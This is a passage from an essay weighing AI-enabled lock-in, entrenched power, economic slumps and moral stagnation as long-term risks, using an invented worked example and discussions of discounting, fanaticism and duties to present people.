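Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lock-in is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. They assume that developers can make AGI reliably pursue the goals they give it, which nobody yet knows how to do. For most of the argument, they also assume an institution with no serious economic or military rival. They admit they can't identify and rule out every way an AI system's values could drift.

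Some of the mechanisms may also matter less than they seem to. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin living forever by uploading his mind. But Finnveden and colleagues mention Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Coups, revolts and wars remove most dictators before they die of old age. Immortality would therefore make little difference unless AI also dealt with those threats.

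Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously and has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing engineering argument, but it leaves open whether people with the power to lock in their values would choose to.

A broader objection is that the effects of anything people do today will "wash out" over time, as the plans of most past rulers did. If so, MacAskill's two-factor model would be much less persuasive, because people today could improve only the first few centuries of the future. He replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. That is a good reason to think the future could settle, but not to think that it will do so this century or that anyone can influence where.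 Some historical evidence supports his view that people will try to influence it. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people from 1209 to 1229, and by 1350 the faith had disappeared from Europe.

Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, objects that people must also be able to predict whether their efforts will make the distant future better or worse, and that MacAskill offers no argument that they can. This is too harsh about power concentration, since MacAskill does argue that people who become dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and can avoid hearing opposing views. The objection is much stronger for stagnation, because someone who tries to guide moral progress might entrench a mistake.

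### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. They compare a slump, a small group that entrenches its power, and a long period of moral stagnation. The unit is one year of everything a society values, so losing half of that for two years would be a loss of 1. The calculation is:

> expected loss = probability × yearly loss × years

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss in year t counts as 1 ÷ 1.03^t of its full size, so each year of delay reduces its weight by about 3 per cent. The last two rows show how much expected loss a fixed amount of effort would prevent.

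| | Slump | Entrenched power | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly loss | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Years | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss | 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Expected loss, discounted at 3% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Share of the risk that the effort removes | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Loss prevented | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| Loss prevented, discounted at 3% | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

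Each harm ranks first in at least one row. Stagnation has the largest expected loss because it lasts so long. Entrenched power ranks first when the comparison includes how much effort would achieve, and the slump ranks first when the comparison also discounts future years. Serious people hold all of these positions. A finance ministry normally discounts the future and prefers policies with a record of success, while many philosophers think a year of freedom matters equally whenever it occurs.

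Duration accounts for more of the differences than probability does. The 2 per cent for entrenched power is well below the expert panel's figure for power centralization because it covers only a regime that would last for centuries. Without discounting, entrenched power ranks first only if it lasts more than about 83 years. If it lasted about 14 years, as autocratic regimes typically have, it would rank last. The slump would rank first if its effects lasted more than 30 years, which they might if AI permanently damaged wages, though such damage would probably also be harder to prevent. Stagnation would rank first if the same effort removed 1.2 per cent of the risk instead of 0.5 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these shares for AI, and reasonable guesses could easily differ by that much.

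The harms may also affect one another. Suppose a slump raises the chance of entrenched power from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of a slump, the overall chance of entrenched power is still 2 per cent:

> 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%

Without discounting, removing a tenth of the slump risk would then prevent a loss of 0.12, six times as much as before and twice as much as direct work on power concentration would. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future could therefore have good reason to work on unemployment, provided slumps make democracies this much more fragile.

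### Discounting and people not yet born

Economists have two main reasons for discounting. People may simply care less about later years, and future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. A standard formula adds the two together:

> discount rate = impatience + (how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer × growth rate)

In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set impatience at only 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With growth of 1.3 per cent and a multiplier of 1, his discount rate came to 1.4 per cent. The economist William Nordhaus has used rates above 4 per cent, closer to what investors earn. In the worked example, entrenched power ranks above the slump only when the rate is below about 1.6 per cent, so Stern's rate would favour work on power and Nordhaus's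 would favour work on the slump.

Neither rate suits every kind of loss. The growth part of the formula is a good reason to discount lost income, because rich people need an extra dollar less. But they need free speech and protection from torture no less than other people do, so it is a poor reason to discount lost freedom.

That leaves impatience, which the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 370 deaths 200 years from now, or 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. It's hard to see how a date of birth could justify that. But a small discount for the chance that society won't exist is reasonable. At Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected loss from stagnation falls from 5 to about 3.2, and entrenched power still ranks first once the comparison includes how much the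 effort would achieve.

Someone can reject discounting and still think people owe more to the living. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and governments answer to their present citizens. MacAskill accepts that such special obligations exist, but thinks the long-term consequences also matter a great deal. Another complication, identified by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that large events change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live under a regime in 300 years might never have existed without it. This makes it hard to say that the regime's founders made those people worse off. Parfit still thought their suffering mattered, because it would have been better if other people had lived in freedom instead.

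Someone who counted only the lifetimes of people alive today might stop the calculation after 60 years. The same effort would then prevent a loss of 0.020 from the slump, 0.018 from entrenched power and 0.0015 from stagnation. The first two figures are almost equal, so the case for working on power concentration doesn't require much concern for the distant future. The figure for stagnation is so much smaller that the case for working on it does require such concern, at least with these numbers.

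### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

If a regime could last for a trillion years, even a minute chance of it could outweigh every other concern. Suppose there is a one in 10 million chance of a regime that destroys half of everything people value:

> for a million years: 0.0000001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 0.05
>
> for a trillion years: 0.0000001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 50,000

The first figure is a quarter of the expected loss from the slump, and the second is 250,000 times that loss. Nobody can distinguish a chance of one in 10 million from one in 10 billion, or say whether a regime that had lasted a million years would last a trillion. Following the calculation would nevertheless mean spending all the money on preventing this regime. Philosophers call a rule with this result "fanatical", and it would also reward people for proposing bigger catastrophes.

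One solution is to ignore any risk below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a thousand risks just below the threshold could add up to nearly one in a thousand, which is too much to ignore. Another solution is to cap how bad any outcome can be. With a low enough cap, a trillion years of tyranny would count as hardly worse than a million years, which seems wrong to many people. A more modest solution is to give little weight to probabilities with no evidence behind them. This favours harms with a track record, such as slumps, and could lead people to overlook a danger just because it is new.

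The charge of fanaticism is a weak objection to work on power concentration, because the case for that work doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or trillions of years. A 2 per cent chance of losing, for 200 years, half of what people value is a risk an ordinary insurer would take seriously. The objection is stronger against anyone who ranks power concentration or stagnation first only because of what might happen in distant galaxies.

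### Putting present victims first

A graduate who can't find a first job in 2026 already exists and can say what would help. A funder who pays for a training place can learn within a few years whether it worked, while someone trying to prevent tyranny in the twenty-third century won't live to see whether they succeeded. Many people also think the worst-off have the strongest claim to help. If AI makes future generations very rich, people who lose their livelihoods during the transition may be among the last to be poor.

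Every generation has urgent problems of its own. If each one always put its present victims first, none would pay to prevent harms that take a century to develop. A funder could avoid neglecting either present or future victims by reserving a fixed share of its budget, such as a third, for long-term risks, though any such share would be somewhat arbitrary.

People who give priority to present victims could still rank moral stagnation first, ahead of economic disruption, if they think factory farming is a grave moral error. On that view, its victims are alive now and much worse off than an unemployed graduate, so the ranking does not depend on concern for the distant future.
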